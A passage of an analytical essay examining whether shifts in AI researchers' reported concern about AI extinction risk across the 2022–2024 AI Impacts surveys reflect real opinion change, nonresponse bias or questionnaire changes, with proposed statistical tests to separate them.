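| Dropout in 2022 | People who left were 10 points less concerned than those who stayed | about 2 points |
| New venues in 2023 | Their authors were 5 points less concerned than NeurIPS and ICML authors | 2 points |
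| Selective response | $k$ fell from 1.2 to 1.1 | about 2 points |
| Everyday risks asked first | The block lowered the answers of those who saw it by 4 points | about 2 points |

Together these come to about eight of the ten points. The remaining two are less than one standard error, so chance could account for them. The premises are therefore not independent. A difference far too large for chance alone may be explained by chance plus several small biases.

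Nobody has shown that any of these assumptions is true, and each bias could have run in the opposite direction. If the people who left in 2022 were more worried than those who stayed, the real fall was larger than ten points. But all four are ordinary assumptions about surveys, and it would not be a great coincidence if most of the biases ran in the same direction. The fall from 48% to 38% is good evidence that the two waves differed in some way, but not that researchers became less worried.

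### The rise from 2023 to 2024

These two surveys are easier to compare. AI Impacts used the same six venues in both waves, the interval was again about fourteen months, and the general question that Portfolio describes is the one from 2023. No question-by-question account of the 2024 survey is available, so the question order may have changed again, but nothing suggests that it did. AI Impacts invited some people by mistake but removed their answers.

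The rise itself is much smaller, and the doubled median exaggerates it. Across the three direct versions combined, the share of respondents answering 10% or more rose from 46.5% to 51%, about 2.8 standard errors. The pooled mean rose from 16.6% in 2023 to Portfolio's 18.2% in 2024. The 2023 figure weights the means for the three versions (16.2% for the general version, 19.4% for loss of control and 14.4% within 100 years) by the number of answers. If the answers were as spread out as those to the general question in 2023, the rise of 1.6 points is a little over two standard errors. Chance is an unlikely explanation for the rise, but not nearly as unlikely as for the fall.

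Less bias is needed to explain a smaller rise. The odds of a respondent being concerned went from 0.87 to 1.04, so a 1.2-fold increase in $k$ would be enough. Suppose that 46.5% of researchers were concerned in both years and that 15% of each group answered in 2023. The 2024 result would follow if 11% of concerned researchers and 9% of unconcerned researchers answered that year.

This scenario is plausible because the overall response rate fell by about a third between the waves. At the 2023 rate, roughly 900 more people would have answered in 2024. For the published share to rise by 4.5 points, the response rate would have had to fall by 27% among the concerned and by 39% among the unconcerned. People who find the topic urgent could easily be that much more willing to complete another long questionnaire than people who find it mildly interesting.

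A falling response rate does not always raise the published level of concern. The rate also fell between 2016 and 2023, but the mean probability of an "extremely bad" outcome was 9% in both years. These two surveys show no effect from the falling response rate, though other changes may have offset one.

Answers to other questions can help show whether AI Impacts attracted more people in 2024 who worry about AI in general. If it had, worry about everyday risks should have risen too, but it fell slightly. In 2023, 86% thought false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, and 79% said the same about manipulation of public opinion. Portfolio gives 83% and 77% for 2024. Support for more AI safety research rose only from 70% to 72%.

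The question about the pace of AI progress is more suggestive. About a third of respondents in both waves said that slower progress would make them most optimistic, but the share of all respondents who chose "much slower" rose from 5% to 9%. Some researchers may have become convinced that AI needs to slow down a great deal, or a small, strongly committed group may have become more likely to answer the survey.

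A small group of respondents could account for much of the rise in the mean. The Harvard audience in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, who had chosen to attend a talk on AI risk, gave a mean of 50.5% before the talk, about three times the mean among AI researchers. If people with similar views had made up an extra 4% of the 2024 respondents, the mean on the general question would have risen by 1.4 points, two thirds of the actual rise. This calculation is rough because the audience answered a slightly different question. A little direct evidence suggests that some respondents knew who was behind the survey. According to AI Impacts' FAQ, four people mentioned Grace by first name in their written answers in 2024, and two of them said they were familiar with her. Four people are too few to change the mean much, but most respondents who recognized her name would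 have had no reason to mention it.

There is still a reasonable case that researchers changed their minds. Comparing the same venues and questions avoids most of the problems with the fall from 2022 to 2023. The expected date of HLMI also moved five years closer, and researchers who expect such machines sooner might reasonably worry more. This is only weak evidence of a change of opinion, because people who worry about extinction may also expect HLMI sooner. If so, a change in who answered would move both figures. Concern also did not rise in 2023, the only earlier wave in which the expected date of HLMI moved sharply closer.

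A modest real increase is therefore more plausible here than a real decrease was in 2023, but the published figures are also consistent with a modest change in who answered. The 2024 answers to the long-run impact question would help somewhat, because if they had also risen, a quirk of the direct questions could not fully explain the increase. That would still leave open whether opinions or respondents had changed, since either change would raise the answers to both kinds of question.

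### Evidence that would separate the explanations

AI Impacts could use three kinds of data to distinguish between these explanations. The table shows what each explanation predicts if it is the only one that applies.

| Test | Researchers changed their minds | Different people answered | The questionnaire changed the answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare the same people in both waves | Their answers change | Their answers stay the same | Their answers change |
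| In both waves, pay a sample of nonrespondents much more to answer | The corrected figure changes | The corrected figure stays the same | The corrected figure changes |
| Give the old and new questionnaires to random halves of one wave | The halves agree | The halves agree | The halves differ |

Testing a reported change of mind requires more than one comparison. Comparing the same people's answers across surveys shows whether those answers changed, and comparing the questionnaires shows whether the survey itself caused the change.

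#### Asking the same people again

The matched panel that AI Impacts planned for 2022 was a test of this kind. The Forecasting Research Institute also has a standing panel of AI experts, whose answers appear in its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

Repeat respondents are valuable even in small numbers, because comparing people with themselves removes the differences between one person and another. If $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the answers, $\rho$ the correlation between a person's two answers and $n$ the number of people, the standard error of the average change is

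$$\text{SE} = \sigma\sqrt{\frac{2(1-\rho)}{n}}$$

If the same 400 people answer twice, with a standard deviation of 23 points and a correlation of 0.7 between their two answers, the standard error of the average change is 0.9 points. The comparison of 2023 with 2024 on the general question has a larger standard error, about 1.1 points, even though it includes about 2,000 people.

AI Impacts may already have a panel of this size. If half of the 2,778 respondents to the 2023 survey published at the same venues again, and three in ten of those answered the 2024 survey, more than 400 people would have taken both. All of them should have received the long-run impact question both times. It is unclear whether AI Impacts can still link their answers, but in 2022 it could identify people who had taken earlier surveys.

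People who answer both surveys in a panel may be unusually interested in the subject, and the first survey may have prompted them to think about it. A panel also leaves out people who joined the field after the first survey, so it shows whether individuals changed their minds but not whether the field's average opinion changed.

#### Paying nonrespondents more

The much larger payment Grace suggested would work best if AI Impacts offered it to a random sample of people who had ignored the ordinary invitation. This follow-up group would represent everyone who had not answered, so the corrected figure would weight ordinary respondents by the response rate to the ordinary invitation and the follow-up group by the share who had not answered it.

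If AI Impacts had offered $300 each to 600 nonrespondents from 2024 and half had accepted, the payments would have come to $90,000, a little less than the roughly $100,000 mentioned in its FAQ for paying respondents. If 43% of those who accepted had given a probability of at least 10%, compared with 51% of ordinary respondents, the figure corrected for nonresponse would have been about 44%.

The margin of error would be about five points either way, so a follow-up of this size would reveal a large bias in one wave but could not confirm a 4.5-point change between two waves. Confirming that change would require follow-up groups several times larger. The views of the half who refused even $300 would also remain unknown, although they would be a much smaller share of researchers than the 90% who didn't answer in 2024.

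#### Running two questionnaires side by side

AI Impacts could test whether the new order caused the 2023 fall by giving the 2022 questionnaire to a random quarter of respondents in its next wave. With 500 people on the old version and 1,500 on the new one, the standard error of the difference would be 2.6 points. The test would clearly show a ten-point effect but could miss a four-point one.

The US Current Population Survey, the monthly household survey used to calculate the official unemployment rate, offers a precedent. The Census Bureau and the Bureau of Labor Statistics introduced a redesigned questionnaire in January 1994, after testing it for 18 months on a separate sample of households while the main sample continued with the old one. The comparison suggested that the new questionnaire would raise the measured unemployment rate by about half a percentage point. Without that estimate,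 users of the statistics could have mistaken any jump in January 1994 for a sudden loss of jobs.

The comparison turned out to be misleading, because much of the original gap had come from differences between the two samples. After the switch, the agencies gave the old questionnaire to the separate sample for several months. Anne Polivka and Stephen Miller analyzed both periods in *The CPS after the Redesign* (1998) and concluded that the new questionnaire had little effect on the overall unemployment rate. AI Impacts can avoid this problem more easily than the agencies could, because the ESPAI is online and can randomly assign people to the old or new version after they agree to take part.
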